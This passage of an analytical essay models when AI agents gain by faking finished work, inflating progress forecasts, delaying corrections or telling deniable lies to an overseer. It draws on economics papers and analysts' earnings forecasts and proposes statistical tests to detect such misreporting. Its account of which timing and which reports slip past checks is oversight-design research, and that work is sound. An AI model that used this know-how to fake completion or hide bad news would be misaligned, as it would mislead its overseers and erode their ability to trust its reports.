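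On average, the overseer benefits only from submissions made after the phase of doubt. During that phase, approving a submission gains the overseer 10 half the time and loses 10 the other half, so the average gain is zero. After it, every submission is real. The doubt also hurts honest agents, because half of them finish within the first seven days and the overseer rejects some of their work.

An impatient agent would delay a fake only if approval became more likely with time. If it discounts rewards by 5 percent a day and faking takes effort worth a fifth of the reward, the chance of approval must rise from 88 percent at the start to 100 percent on day 7. If faking took effort worth more than a third of the reward, the agent would do better to keep working, and there would be no phase of doubt. Making faking harder can therefore matter more than moving a check closer. An overseer could make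 it harder for a coding agent by requiring test logs that are difficult to fabricate.

In both models, an agent's reputation improves while it stays silent. The models differ on early reports because one concerns forecasts and the other concerns claims that work is finished. In the migration, an agent that forecasts on day 2 that 90 modules will work may have already found the main obstacles. A claim on day 2 that all the work is finished is more simply explained as a fake, since few agents could have finished by then and any agent could have faked it.

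The models also make different assumptions about honest agents. In Smirnov and Starkov's model, experts can delay their predictions, so they need a reward for speaking early. Boleslavsky and Taylor assume that an ethical agent submits its work as soon as it is ready, so their overseer has no need to reward speed. If honest agents could also hold back finished work, an overseer who distrusted early submissions might teach them to wait.

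### Deadlines and audits

Boleslavsky and Taylor also consider an overseer who can make binding promises. The best policy leads the strategic agent to fake at one specific time, when the overseer has promised to approve. Until then, the agent has a reason to keep working, and everything it submits is real. The overseer must still reject some of these real submissions, because otherwise the agent would fake sooner. Such promises may be hard to keep, because the overseer would rather approve the early submissions, knowing they are real, and reject one that arrives at the promised time, since it is likely fake.

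Li and Libgober (2026), in *The Dynamics of Verification when Searching for Quality*, reach a similar result for an agent who finds projects one after another and cares only about having one chosen. The overseer can pay to verify a project's quality. If verification is cheap and there is plenty of time, the best rule is selective at first but accepts any project at a deadline. The probability of verification falls as the deadline approaches, perhaps because an agent close to guaranteed acceptance gains less by passing off a poor project now. The overseer then needs fewer checks to keep the agent honest.

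Another solution in Boleslavsky and Taylor's model is to let someone more cautious decide. In the simplified calculation, a deputy who treats an approved fake as a loss of 30 instead of 10 approves at random only when three quarters of submissions are real. Each approval then gains the overseer 5 on average instead of zero. The drawback is that the phase of doubt lasts about 21 days, and the chance of approval starts at 74 percent instead of 88 percent.

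The overseer also benefits from being able to run a costly test before approving a project. Boleslavsky and Taylor find that the probability of testing may rise and then fall over time, so testing the earliest submissions most often isn't always best.

Deadlines can also cause faking. *Waiting For Fake News* (Boleslavsky, 2023) models an agent that wants a project to go ahead and an overseer who will cancel it unless good news arrives. The agent can fake the news, but it also values real news, since it doesn't want to launch a bad project either. If the overseer believed everything, a manipulative agent would wait for real news until the last moment and then fake it. An overseer who expected this would ignore good news that arrived at the last moment, which would lead the agent to fake slightly earlier, and so on.

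In equilibrium, the agent does not fake before what Boleslavsky calls a soft deadline. Between that date and a later hard deadline, the agent fakes and the overseer cancels, each at random moments. The soft deadline comes earlier when the overseer thinks the agent is more likely to be manipulative. If manipulative agents are fairly rare, the overseer can do better by promising to believe good news until the hard deadline, because the agent then has no reason to fake any earlier.

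The two papers place faking at opposite ends of the project because the agents have different motives. Boleslavsky and Taylor's agent is impatient for a reward, while the agent in *Waiting For Fake News* fears cancellation and would fake even if perfectly patient. An overseer who rewards early completion should therefore be most suspicious at the beginning, and one who threatens to cancel a slow project should be most suspicious shortly before deciding whether to cancel.

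### Lies that never enter the record

The models of forecasts and finished work above assume that observers draw correct conclusions from everything they see. In practice, an overseer may rely on a score that counts a lie only if it is detected. In *Dynamic Persuasion*, Arcaklioglu and Eksin (2026) study such a score for a seller who makes claims to a series of buyers. When the seller has bad news, an honest admission raises the score, a detected lie lowers it, and an undetected lie leaves it unchanged.

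Let *H* be the share of bad news that the seller reports honestly, and *d* the probability that someone detects a lie. If the seller's behaviour stays the same, the score settles around:

*H*/(*H* + *d*(1 − *H*))

A seller who admits half of its bad news, and whose lies are detected one time in five, gets a score of 83 percent. If every lie were detected, the score would be 50 percent. An overseer who knows the detection rate can calculate the 50 percent figure from the 83 percent score, but Arcaklioglu and Eksin assume, without deriving it, that the buyers in their model take the score at face value.

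When the score adjusts slowly, the seller does at least as well by keeping its score at one level as it does through cycles of building up a good reputation and then exploiting it. If buyers correct for undetected lies, the seller's best policy is either complete honesty or constant lying. Cycles do benefit the seller in simulations with seasonal demand, which fits Sobel's argument that a sender saves its credibility for when it is most valuable. *The Confidence Game* (2026), a model of people delegating tasks to AI, also finds that an agent benefits from bluffing if its reputation survives a failure.

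A distant check can inflate a score in much the same way. If an agent starts overstating its progress today and the first check is ten days away, its false reports do not affect its score for ten days, while any honest admissions may count immediately. The overseer can reduce this bias by leaving every report, whether good or bad news, out of the score until it has been checked.

An overseer may not need to dismiss an agent after catching it in a lie. *Mutual Reputation and Trust in a Repeated Sender–Receiver Game* (Lukyanov, 2025) models a relationship in which a detected deception leads either to termination or to a punishment of limited length. The limited punishment can support the same thresholds for inspection and deception as termination.

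Reputation may also change which lies people tell. Tergiman and Villeval (2021), in *The Way People Lie in Markets*, ran an experiment in which some lies could be detected afterwards and others remained deniable. When participants could build a reputation, they replaced detectable lies with deniable ones. If AI agents responded the same way, an overseer who tracked their records might see fewer false claims about finished modules but more inflated forecasts.

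## Why agents hold back corrections, and how a series of reports gives this away

A second report is harder to give honestly than a first, because the overseer can compare the two. If the agent in the migration forecasts on day 2 that 95 modules will work, and on day 6 that 78 will, the drop suggests that its first forecast was poor. *On the incentives for security analysts to revise their earnings forecasts* (Trueman, 1990) showed that this problem can make analysts reluctant to revise their forecasts when new information arrives. Their published forecasts then lag behind what they know, and anyone who judges them by those forecasts underestimates their information.

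### How an old report pulls on a new one

Suppose the agent reported 95 on day 2, when its best estimate was 85, and by day 9 its estimate has fallen to 71. It no longer gains anything from a flattering number, but it faces two costs. The check on day 10 brings a penalty of 0.05 times the square of the honesty gap. The overseer also loses confidence in an agent that changes its forecast, which costs the agent 0.05 times the square of the visible change. For a day-9 report of *r*, the total cost is:

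0.05(*r* − 71)² + 0.05(*r* − 95)²

This is lowest halfway between the two numbers, at 83, where the honesty gap is 12. Reporting 83 gives the agent a penalty of 14.4, while admitting 71 would give it 28.8. If it had honestly reported 85 on day 2, it would now report 78, with a gap of 7. So even after an honest first report, the agent holds back some of the bad news in the second, and the 10 false points from day 2 add another 5 to the gap on day 9.

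The overseer can reduce the gap without changing the check. If a visible change hurt the agent only a fifth as much, the agent would report 75 instead of 83.

### Bold at first, stubborn later

*Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers* (Prendergast and Stole, 1996) models a manager who decides each period how much to invest in a project of unknown profitability. The manager wants to earn a profit and to look like a fast learner. At first the manager exaggerates new information, and later becomes unwilling to act on it. *Learning from Experts* (Valsecchi, 2018), a survey of such models, explains that observers expect a capable manager to change the investment a lot at first and very little later.

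A version of the migration shows why. Suppose that before the work starts, the final count has an expected value of 80 and a standard deviation of 10. Each day, an agent gets a noisy reading of the final count. The readings of an able agent have a standard error of 5 modules, and those of a weaker agent have a standard error of 10. If both are honest and all errors are normally distributed and independent, their revisions have these typical sizes:

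| Revision | Able agent | Weaker agent |
|---|---|---|
| First | 8.9 modules | 7.1 modules |
| Second | 3.0 modules | 4.1 modules |
| Third | 1.8 modules | 2.9 modules |

An able agent trusts its first reading more than a less able agent does, so it makes a larger first revision and then has less left to learn. A large first revision therefore suggests ability, while a large third one looks like a correction of earlier mistakes. This gives both agents a reason to overstate their first revision and understate the later ones.

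In this model, observers judge the manager from the investments alone, so the manager is stubborn whether or not there is a check. If the forecasts change less towards day 10, an overseer can't conclude from this that the agent has become more certain.

### When a change of mind signals ability

In Prendergast and Stole's model, admitting an earlier mistake always hurts the manager's reputation. Li (2005), in *Mind Changes and the Design of Reporting Protocols*, finds conditions under which admitting one helps. An agent gets an early and a late signal about whether a project is good or bad, and reports after each. The project's true quality then becomes known. An able agent's early signal is right with probability *p*₀ and its late signal with the higher probability *p*₁. A mediocre agent's early signal is no better than a coin toss, and its late signal is right with probability *r*. Each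 agent knows its own type, and its future pay depends on its reputation.

When the two signals conflict, the agent has to decide how far to trust the late one. Li says that the able agent improves faster if:

(1 − *r*)/*r* ≥ *p*₀(1 − *p*₁)/(*p*₁(1 − *p*₀))

The left side is the odds that a mediocre agent's late signal is the wrong one, and the right side is the same odds for an able agent. When the condition holds, the able agent is more confident in its late signal and more willing to change its mind.

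An able agent can have better signals at both dates and still have less reason than a mediocre one to trust its late signal when the two conflict. If *p*₀ = 0.8, *p*₁ = 0.85 and *r* = 0.7, the able agent puts the chance that its late signal is right at 59 percent, and the mediocre agent puts it at 70 percent. Li shows that when the mediocre agent improves faster and *p*₀ is high enough, both types repeat their early report, so the overseer learns nothing from the late one.

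Now suppose that *p*₀ = 0.7, *p*₁ = 0.9 and *r* = 0.6, so the condition holds. Half of all agents are able. The overseer rehires only agents whose final reputation is above about 55 percent, and pays them in proportion to how far their reputation exceeds that threshold. In equilibrium, able agents always report their late signal. Mediocre agents stick to their early report in 40 percent of conflicts.

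| Early report | Late report | Final reputation | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 62% | 7.1 |
| Wrong | Right | 60% | 4.8 |
| Right | Wrong | 37% | 0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 9% | 0 |

A mediocre agent with conflicting signals has a 60 percent chance of earning 4.8 if it changes its report, and a 40 percent chance of earning 7.1 if it repeats it. Both choices are worth about 2.85 on average, so it is willing to make either. An able agent is 79 percent sure of its late signal, so it clearly does better by changing its report.

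As a result, the two reports agree for 70 percent of mediocre agents but only 66 percent of able ones. An overseer who sees a change of mind should therefore raise the probability that the agent is able from 50 to 53 percent, even before learning the truth. In general, a change of mind signals ability if mediocre agents repeat themselves in more than (2*p*₀ − 1)(2*p*₁ − 1) of conflicts, which is 32 percent here.

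This requires pay that rises steeply for the best reputations. Li finds that consistency remains the better sign of ability if pay rises in a straight line with reputation, or if agents don't know how able they are. The second case may be more realistic for AI agents that misjudge their own chances of success.

Experts may also change their reports to hedge. Woo (2022), in *Truth-telling Outcomes in a Reputational Cheap-talk Game with Binary Types*, studies experts who don't know their own ability. Even an expert whose two signals agree may contradict the early report, because opposite reports guarantee one right and one wrong, and so a middling reputation. Complete honesty requires that the gain from the worst reputation to the middling one be worth about as much as the gain from the middling one to the best. A direct reward for a correct last report makes the two gains more equal. If the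 late signal's odds of being right are 1.5 times the early signal's, the ratio of the gains must lie between 2/3 and 3/2. Gains of 1 and 4 fail this condition, but a reward of 5 raises them to 6 and 9, which just satisfy it.

### One final report or several

An overseer could avoid the problem by asking for a single report at the end. In Li's model, the agent then reports its late signal honestly because it has no earlier report to defend, but the overseer never learns the early signal. Asking for both signals at the end doesn't recover it, because the agent changes its account of the early signal to match the late one. The overseer can get an honest report of the early signal only by asking for it before the late one arrives.

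In the example with the table, a single final report is right 75 percent of the time. When agents give two reports, mediocre agents repeat their first one in 40 percent of conflicts. Two good reports therefore make it only 74 percent likely that the project is good, compared with 80 percent if agents reported both signals honestly. A change from bad to good makes it 70 percent likely, compared with 68 percent under honest reporting. An overseer who needed to be 78 percent sure before launching could act on two good reports if they were honest, but with these agents would never launch under either system. An overseer who needed to be only 72 percent sure would do better with a single final report, because any good one would be enough to launch. With two reports, this overseer could launch after two good ones but not after a change from bad to good.

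Li reaches the following general conclusions:

- A sequence is better if agents report honestly at both dates.
- A single final report is better if all agents would repeat their early report.
- If only mediocre agents sometimes repeat themselves, a single report is better when able agents are extremely rare. A sequence can be better when they are more common and the decision requires precise information.

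Mediocre agents can misreport what they know even when able agents are very rare. In one of Li's examples, only one agent in a thousand is able. An able agent's early signal is right 95 percent of the time, and its late signal is always right. A mediocre agent's early signal is right half the time, and its late signal 90 percent of the time. Yet when the two signals conflict, mediocre agents stick to their early report half the time, to look like an able agent, which would usually be right both times. Their final reports are therefore right only 70 percent of the time.

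The overseer may not be able to prevent early reports, though. Li points out that able agents may volunteer an early opinion to stand out, which pressures the others to do the same.

### When a colleague agrees

*Peer Feedback and Forecast Revision* (Lukyanov, 2026) adds a second forecaster. Both forecasters make a forecast, receive new evidence and forecast again. Before the second forecast, a platform can show one of them the other's first forecast. The decision maker eventually sees everything, so the platform controls only what the forecaster knows while revising.

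Hearing that a colleague agreed makes a weaker forecaster less likely to revise. In Lukyanov's main numerical case, when new evidence conflicts with the old, a weaker forecaster repeats the first forecast less than 25 percent of the time without feedback, but more than half the time after hearing of agreement. Hiding all feedback also removes news of disagreement, which encourages the forecaster to revise. In this case, hiding all feedback leads to fewer correct decisions than showing all of it.

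Under the most accurate rule, the platform reveals between 71 and 79 percent of agreements and no disagreements. Silence then suggests that the colleague may have disagreed, which is enough to make the weaker forecaster follow the new evidence. With two colleagues, the platform can get a similar effect by sending a confirmation only when both agree.

The gains are small. At one setting, the best rule produces about three more correct decisions per thousand than full disclosure. The rule treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. If missing an event is nine times as bad as a false alarm, hiding all feedback works better than this rule.

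### Why corrections wait for the last report

Suppose the agent in the migration receives a penalty of 8 for any visible revision, whatever its size, and the overseer compares only the last report with the outcome. The agent reported 95 on day 2, and on day 6 its best estimate is 78. Correcting the forecast on day 6 and again on day 9 brings a total penalty of 16, while repeating 95 on day 6 and reporting 71 on day 9 brings a penalty of 8. Waiting also leaves time for good news that would make a correction unnecessary.

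The honesty gap therefore grows from 10 points on day 2 to 17 on day 6, and then falls to zero the day before the check. If the overseer also penalised the gap in the day-6 report at the usual rate, repeating 95 would add a penalty of 14.45, and the agent would do better to correct it on day 6. It would then leave 78 unchanged on day 9, because the penalty for a gap of 7 is only 2.45.

The correction is sudden because the penalty for each revision is fixed. If the penalty instead rises with the square of the change, as in the earlier example, two steps of 12 points incur half the penalty of one step of 24, so the agent lowers its forecast gradually.

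Adding a report just before the check can make earlier ones less honest. *Mind Changes in Designing Reporting Systems* (Li, 2003) presents an earlier version of the model, with three reports. If able agents learn a lot just before the last report, a mediocre agent that gave a false second report corrects it in the third. The agent knows it will have this chance, so it is more willing to give the false second report. Li calls this the "better late than never" effect.

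If able agents learn little at the end, a mediocre agent that gave a false second report may repeat it in the third. This "escalation effect" makes the second report more honest, because the agent foresees that it may repeat a false report and that being wrong three times would badly damage its reputation.

### Predictable revisions

An overseer can look for delayed corrections without knowing the true state of the work when each report arrives. Suppose every report gives the probability of the same event, such as all tests passing on day 10. An honest agent's probability today is the average of the probabilities it might give tomorrow. If it expected to give a lower number tomorrow, it would already have a reason to lower today's. A series with this property is called a martingale. The probability can rise or fall sharply, but nobody should be able to predict the direction from the earlier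 reports.

*Forecasting Efficiency* (Nordhaus, 1987) turned this into a test. If forecasts use all the information available, each revision should be uncorrelated with the revisions before it. In 50 of 51 tests on forecasts of the economy, energy use and oil prices, Nordhaus found a positive correlation: a revision in one direction tended to be followed by another in the same direction.

When an agent holds back corrections, each revision to its reports partly predicts the next. Suppose bad news lowers its estimate from 90 to 70 percent, but each report moves only halfway from the last report to the current estimate. If no more news arrives, it reports 80, 75 and 72.5 percent, so each revision is half the size of the one before. Over many runs with further news, the next revision would still be half of the last one on average. Financial analysts respond slowly to their own errors, which can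 produce a similar pattern.

A single run of falling forecasts proves little, since honest forecasts can also fall three times in a row. *Rational expectations and fixed event forecasts*, a study of UK inflation forecasts published by the Bank of England, typically had 23 monthly forecasts for each outcome. An AI agent may send only a few reports per task. *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts* (1997) handles short series of forecasts by pooling them across many events.

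The test misses some patterns until the outcome arrives, which matters when the check is distant. If the agent's forecasts of the module count are always exactly 10 too high, its revisions are the same as they would be without the inflation. An agent that says 90 percent every day makes no revisions. The overseer can expose either pattern only by treating the final outcome as the last entry in the series.

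### How far honest probabilities should move

In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) test the size of the movements. They measure the uncertainty of a probability *p* as *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest at 50 percent and zero at 0 and 100 percent, and movement as the sum of the squared changes in the probability. If someone starts with the correct probability and updates it correctly, the movement must, on average, equal the reduction in uncertainty.

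To see why, suppose a probability changes from *p* to *q*. The movement minus the reduction in uncertainty is:

(*q* − *p*)² − [*p*(1 − *p*) − *q*(1 − *q*)] = (2*p* − 1)(*p* − *q*)

For an honest and accurate forecaster, *q* equals *p* on average, so the right side averages zero at every step. No uncertainty remains once the outcome is known, so the expected movement over the whole series equals the initial uncertainty, *p*(1 − *p*), no matter how the news arrives.

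The probability that two coin tosses both come up heads starts at 25 percent. If the first toss is tails, it falls to zero, a movement of 0.0625. If the first toss is heads, it rises to 50 percent and then goes to either zero or 100 percent, for a total movement of 0.3125. The average movement is 0.1875, which equals 0.25 × 0.75.

Now suppose an agent reports a 0.9 chance of success throughout every run, but 40 percent of the runs fail. The only movement comes when the check reveals the outcome:

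| Outcome | Share of runs | Squared movement |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 60% | (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 |
| Failure | 40% | (0 − 0.9)² = 0.81 |

The average is 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.33. If 0.9 had been the correct probability, the average would have been 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. So the reports have more than three times as much movement as they should.

A single failed run would not be enough to show this. Augenblick and Rabin calculate that, for an initial probability of 0.9, total movement must exceed 1.64 before one series can be rejected with 95 percent confidence. A drop from 0.9 to zero gives 0.81. For their main test, which averages over many series, they recommend a total movement of at least 3 as a rule of thumb. At 0.33 per run, that takes about ten runs.

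Gradual corrections are harder to catch this way. Suppose that in the failed runs the agent instead reports 0.9, then 0.6, then 0.3, before the outcome takes the probability to zero. The movement in each failed run is only 0.27, and the average over all runs is 0.114, close to the expected 0.09. Nordhaus's test works much better here, because each reported drop of 0.3 is followed by another of the same size. An overseer should use both tests.

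An agent can also pass both tests while hiding what it knows. If it reports 0.6 throughout every run and 60 percent of runs succeed, the average movement equals the expected 0.24, even if the agent knew on day 6 which runs would fail. The overseer needs other evidence of what the agent knew, such as its log, to find out whether it held that information back.

### Why percentage complete does not work

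An honest agent that reports the work as 60 percent complete expects this number to rise, so predictable changes in it are not a sign of trouble. The overseer should instead ask for the probability of a fixed final event, such as at least 80 modules working on day 10.

Nordhaus's test still applies to forecasts of a final quantity, such as the number of working modules or the percentage complete on day 10, because an honest forecast should have no predictable revisions. The formula *p*(1 − *p*) does not apply to these forecasts. Augenblick and Rabin show that any series of expected values, however much it swings, can be likely for a rational forecaster if the possible outcomes are spread widely enough. Probabilities avoid this problem because their only possible final values are 0 and 1.

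When the agent forecasts a quantity, the expected movement equals the expected reduction in variance, so the agent would also have to report how uncertain it is. In the earlier example with a daily standard deviation of 4 modules, the variance ten days before the check is 160. The squared daily revisions of an honest forecast should therefore add up to 160 on average.

### Dishonesty or poor judgment

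An agent that sincerely believed it had a 90 percent chance of success in every run would produce the same average movement of 0.33 as one that reported 90 percent without believing it. The tests compare an agent's reports with those of an honest forecaster who reasons correctly, so a failure could come from either dishonesty or faulty reasoning.

People often fail these tests even when they have no obvious reason to deceive. Augenblick and Rabin found that the predictions of more than 3,000 people about geopolitical events moved 20 percent too much. *How Much Can I Make?* (Brown and Chan, 2025) found that movement in survey respondents' wage expectations was more than five times the reduction in uncertainty. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found in experiments and market data that people react too much to weak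 evidence and too little to strong evidence.

Random variation in a model's answers is another possible cause. If an agent's stated probability varies with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points each time someone asks, this adds about 0.02 to the expected movement per revision, or about 0.2 over ten revisions. That is more than twice the total movement expected from a starting probability of 0.9.

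To separate dishonesty from poor judgment, the overseer can ask a copy of the agent for a private estimate at the time of each report and apply the same tests to the reports and the private estimates. If both fail in the same way, poor judgment is the simpler explanation. If the private estimates pass while the reports stay at 0.9, the agent is probably holding back corrections.

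## What analysts' forecasts show as earnings day approaches

Financial analysts forecast a company's earnings per share, which is its profit divided by the number of its shares. They can revise the forecast many times before the company publishes the actual figure on a date known in advance. Researchers can therefore compare hundreds of thousands of forecasts, made at different times before publication, with the published earnings.

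The check hardly varies. The company almost always reports its earnings, anyone can read the result, and an error of one cent is visible. Interruption is therefore unlikely to explain any change in forecasts over the year. Repair is also an unlikely explanation, because an analyst can't raise a company's profit. The remaining explanations are delay, deniability and the possibility that analysts benefit more from a high forecast at some times than at others.

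But the records show only the report error, not the honesty gap, so researchers have to infer dishonesty by comparing analysts with different incentives. Below, "bias" means the average report error, which is positive when forecasts are too high.

### From too high to slightly too low

In *The Walk-down to Beatable Analyst Forecasts* (2004), Richardson, Teoh and Wysocki studied forecasts for US companies from 1984 to 2001. For each company, they took the median forecast in each 30-day block before the announcement and divided its error by the share price to make companies comparable. In every part of the period, the typical forecast started too high and fell as the announcement approached. Before 1992, it never fell below actual earnings. From 1992 to 1994, it fell below actual earnings two to three months before the announcement, and from 1995, three to four months before.

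The working paper *The Walkdown to Beatable Analyst Forecasts* (2001) reports the size of the errors in 681,413 forecasts of annual earnings from 1983 to 1998. At a share price of $30, the median forecast was 8.4 cents too high in the twelfth month before the announcement. In the last month, it was 0.9 cents too low in 1992–94 and 1.5 cents too low in 1995–98. The mean forecast in the twelfth month was 27 cents too high, more than three times the median error, so a minority of very high forecasts produced much of the average bias.

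The direction of the errors also changed. In the twelfth month before earnings day, companies with forecasts above earnings outnumbered those with forecasts below by 19 percentage points. The two groups were about equal by the third month before, and in the last month companies with low forecasts outnumbered those with high ones by 11 points.

A cent or two matters because investors care whether a company beats the latest forecast. Richardson and colleagues cite evidence that the share price falls more after a miss than it rises after a beat of the same size. They also cite evidence that companies gain from beating the final forecast even if analysts lowered it late in the quarter.

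The bias changes sign because a high forecast helps the company early in the year, while a forecast it can beat helps it on earnings day. If nearness only made analysts more honest, the bias would shrink to zero instead. In the earlier model, where the best gap is *b*/(2*k*), this shift turns the gain *b* negative. With *k* = 0.05, a fall in *b* from 1 to −0.2 moves the best gap from 10 points to −2, even if the penalty for a false report stays the same all year.

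Companies' quarterly results partly check an annual forecast before the year ends. By the last months of the year, an analyst already knows most of the annual figure. Richardson and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on forecasts for single quarters. Here too, the median forecast went from too high to too low before the announcement, and only in the 1990s.

### Why the bias could shrink without a change in rewards

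Aiolfi, Rodriguez and Timmermann (2008), in *Do Analysts Trade off Bias and Uncertainty?*, suggest that analysts add a safety margin. Suppose a forecast that is too low costs an analyst more than one that is equally far too high, perhaps because it offends managers whose help the analyst needs. Let *e* be earnings minus the forecast. The analyst's loss is:

(exp(*ψe*) − *ψe* − 1)/*ψ*

For small errors, this is close to *ψe*²/2, which treats both directions alike. For large errors, the exponential term makes a low forecast much more costly, and a higher *ψ* strengthens this effect. If earnings are normally distributed around the analyst's best estimate *μ* with variance *σ*², the expected loss is smallest when the average value of exp(*ψe*) is exactly 1. That happens at a forecast of:

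*μ* + *ψσ*²/2

The second term, the honesty gap, is proportional to the variance, so doubling the standard deviation quadruples the gap. If equally large surprises arrive each month, the gap is also proportional to the time left, as in the deniability formula. Here, though, the gap arises because the analyst is guarding against a serious mistake, and it doesn't depend on anyone making allowances for errors.

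Aiolfi and colleagues tested the model on the 30 companies in the Dow Jones index from 1986 to 2004, using the average forecast for each company. The table shows their results in cents per share. The last column reduces the 12-month bias in proportion to the variance, as the formula implies.

| Months before the announcement | Standard deviation of errors | Average bias | Bias implied by the formula |
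|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 | 10.9 | 10.9 |
| 9 | 9 | 8.5 | 6.1 |
| 6 | 7 | 5.7 | 3.7 |
| 3 | 4 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 3 | −0.5 | 0.7 |

The comparison is rough, partly because the standard deviation, unlike the average bias, gives more weight to companies with predictable earnings. One company also has a large effect on the average bias. Analysts overestimated its earnings by $1.18 on average at 12 months, and without it the average bias would be about 7 cents at 12 months and almost exactly zero at one month. But the change of sign does not depend on that company. Forecasts were too high at 12 months for 23 of the 30 companies, and for 15 of those they were too low at one month.

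The formula can't produce that change, because a safety margin never falls below zero. Aiolfi and colleagues suggest that the change happens because companies want to meet expectations and because any remaining bias becomes easier to notice near the announcement. Easier detection would explain why a bias disappears, but only the companies' wish to meet expectations could explain why it reverses.

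They also argue that if analysts were simply irrational, there would be no reason for the bias to shrink steadily. I think they dismiss honest overoptimism too quickly. An analyst who sincerely overrates the unfinished part of the year will become less wrong as that part shrinks, as the agent in the migration example did.

Selective coverage could have the same effect. Suppose three analysts expect earnings of $1.10, $1.00 and $0.90, and the most pessimistic one decides not to follow the company. The average published forecast is then $1.05, although nobody has misreported anything. As information arrives, the analysts' estimates converge and the bias fades. Richardson and colleagues mention both overoptimism and selective coverage as possible causes of forecasts starting too high, but neither cause explains why they end up too low.

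### Who gains from a beatable forecast

Richardson and colleagues trace the low final forecasts to managers who want to sell shares. During the 1990s, companies gave managers more of their pay in stock options, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price. Until May 1991, managers who used an option had to hold the shares for six months or give up the profit. After that, many could sell immediately. By 1997, 80 percent of companies also barred managers from trading at certain times, usually in the last two months before an earnings announcement. Managers therefore sold mostly just after the announcement, when a disappointing result would cost them most.

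The data fit this account. Across 53,653 company-quarters, earnings met or beat the final forecast 66 percent of the time when insiders were net sellers in the 20 trading days after the announcement, and 54 percent when they weren't. But insiders might sell because the results were unexpectedly good, so Richardson and colleagues looked at quarters that began with a forecast above earnings. In those quarters, the final forecast was at or below earnings 27 percent of the time when insiders then sold, and 21 percent when they didn't.

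This is better evidence that managers guided analysts downward, although a company that recovered late in the quarter could produce the same sequence. Even among the sellers, forecasts that were too high at the start of the quarter were still too high at the end 73 percent of the time.

Ke and Yu (2006), in *The Effect of Issuing Biased Earnings Forecasts on Analysts' Access to Management*, argue that managers rewarded cooperative analysts with private information. Ke and Yu sorted analysts from 1983 to mid-2000 by whether their first and last forecasts were above actual earnings. Analysts whose first forecast was above earnings and whose last was at or below earnings were more accurate than the others and less likely to lose their jobs.

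Analysts who stayed low throughout did not do equally well, though they should have if managers had cared only about beating the last forecast. The advantages were larger at companies with heavy insider selling and at companies whose earnings were hard to predict, where a manager's help is more useful. They also appeared at brokerages without an investment bank, so investment banking fees can't be the whole explanation.

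These analysts were also more experienced, worked for larger brokerages and were more likely to be "All-Stars", a title based on a survey of investors. So it is unclear how much of their access to managers came from the biased forecasts and how much they already had as influential analysts.

*Analyzing the Analysts* (2003) found that, among equally accurate analysts, those who were more optimistic than the consensus (the average or median forecast) were more likely to move to a better job. For analysts who covered shares that their own employer had helped to sell, such moves depended less on accuracy and more on optimism.

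*Career Concerns of Banking Analysts* (Horton, Serafeim and Wu, 2017) has a stronger design because it compares forecasts by the same people. Analysts who cover banks sometimes forecast the earnings of a possible future employer. From 1999 to 2006, analysts outside the top banks made relatively higher first forecasts and lower last forecasts for banks that employed analysts than for those that did not. Analysts whose last forecast was low were also more likely to move to a more prestigious firm, but only if the forecast was for a potential employer.

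In 2003, a legal agreement called the Global Settlement stopped large banks from funding their research with money from investment banking, and analysts' jobs became scarcer. The pattern became stronger afterward, which fits a concern about jobs. It should have weakened if analysts had biased their forecasts to win investment banking business. Horton and colleagues did not assign analysts to banks at random, but the two groups of banks were similar in size, valuation and the number of analysts who followed them.

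In 2015, a journal retracted a paper whose experiment had seemed to settle whether analysts deliberately walk down their forecasts. In the paper, Libby, Hunton and colleagues (2008) reported that 81 experienced analysts had made forecasts early and late in a quarter, and that those with a good relationship with management shifted more strongly from optimism to pessimism than those whose only incentive was accuracy. According to the *Retraction Statement* (2015), Hunton had gathered the data, and a university investigation had found that he committed misconduct in connection with two published articles. His three co-authors said they could not confirm that the data were valid, while Hunton maintained that they were. The experiment therefore can't count as evidence either way, and the case for a deliberate walk-down rests on field data.

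### How many analysts cross over

The consensus forecast can fall from above actual earnings to below them even when most analysts' forecasts don't. Suppose five analysts start with forecasts that are 6, 4 and 2 cents too high and 1 and 2 cents too low, so the median is 2 cents too high. If the first three each lower their forecast by 3 cents, the median becomes 1 cent too low, although only the third analyst's forecast has gone from too high to too low.

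Jensen, Plumlee and Yohn (2022), in *Understanding Analyst Behavior*, followed individual analysts from 2002 to 2017. For 182,712 combinations of analyst, company and year, they compared the first and last forecasts with the result:

| First forecast | Last forecast | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Above earnings | Below earnings | 23.6% |
| Above earnings | Above earnings | 24.5% |
| Below earnings | Below earnings | 39.6% |
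| Below earnings | Above earnings | 12.3% |

Less than a quarter of the forecasts crossed from above earnings to below, and Jensen and colleagues conclude that the walk-down isn't pervasive. They point out that if all four patterns were equally likely, each would have a 25 percent share. But there is little reason to expect equal shares, and the table also shows that 49 percent of the forecasts that began above earnings ended below, while only 24 percent of those that began below ended above.

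The count also depends on how walking down is defined. An analyst who cuts a forecast from 20 cents too high to 5 cents too high has walked it down in the sense used so far, but Jensen and colleagues count this as staying above earnings. On average, forecasts in their sample fell from well above earnings to slightly above.

Their evidence against a deliberate strategy is stronger. Among forecasts that began too high, about as many ended just above earnings as just below, except among those that began only slightly too high. An analyst aiming for a beatable number should have ended just below more often. The behaviour also didn't persist. When an analyst crossed downward for a company, the same analyst had done so for that company the year before in 27.8 percent of cases, not much more than the overall rate of 23.6 percent. Only 10 of 4,459 analysts crossed downward every time.

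The results also cast doubt on management guidance, meaning a company's own statements about its expected earnings, as an explanation for the downward crossings. Analysts crossed downward in 22.9 percent of cases when managers issued guidance and in 24.1 percent when they didn't. But analysts were more likely to start below earnings when managers issued guidance, so managers may have got low forecasts from the start that analysts didn't need to lower later.

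Ke and Yu's data end just before October 2000, when a US rule called Regulation Fair Disclosure stopped companies from privately giving important information to selected analysts. Once managers could no longer reward analysts this way, analysts had less reason to follow the older pattern.

The most common path in the table, starting and staying too low, also gives the company a forecast it can beat. Analysts who started below actual earnings were 9 to 38 percent more likely to end just below them than just above, depending on how low they had started. They can stay low by leaving good news out of the forecast. Research described in the business magazine CFO found that analysts were more likely to convey good news than bad news without changing their forecasts. In reports to clients, some predicted that a company would beat or miss a forecast they had left unchanged, and predictions of a beat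 were about 30 percent more common.

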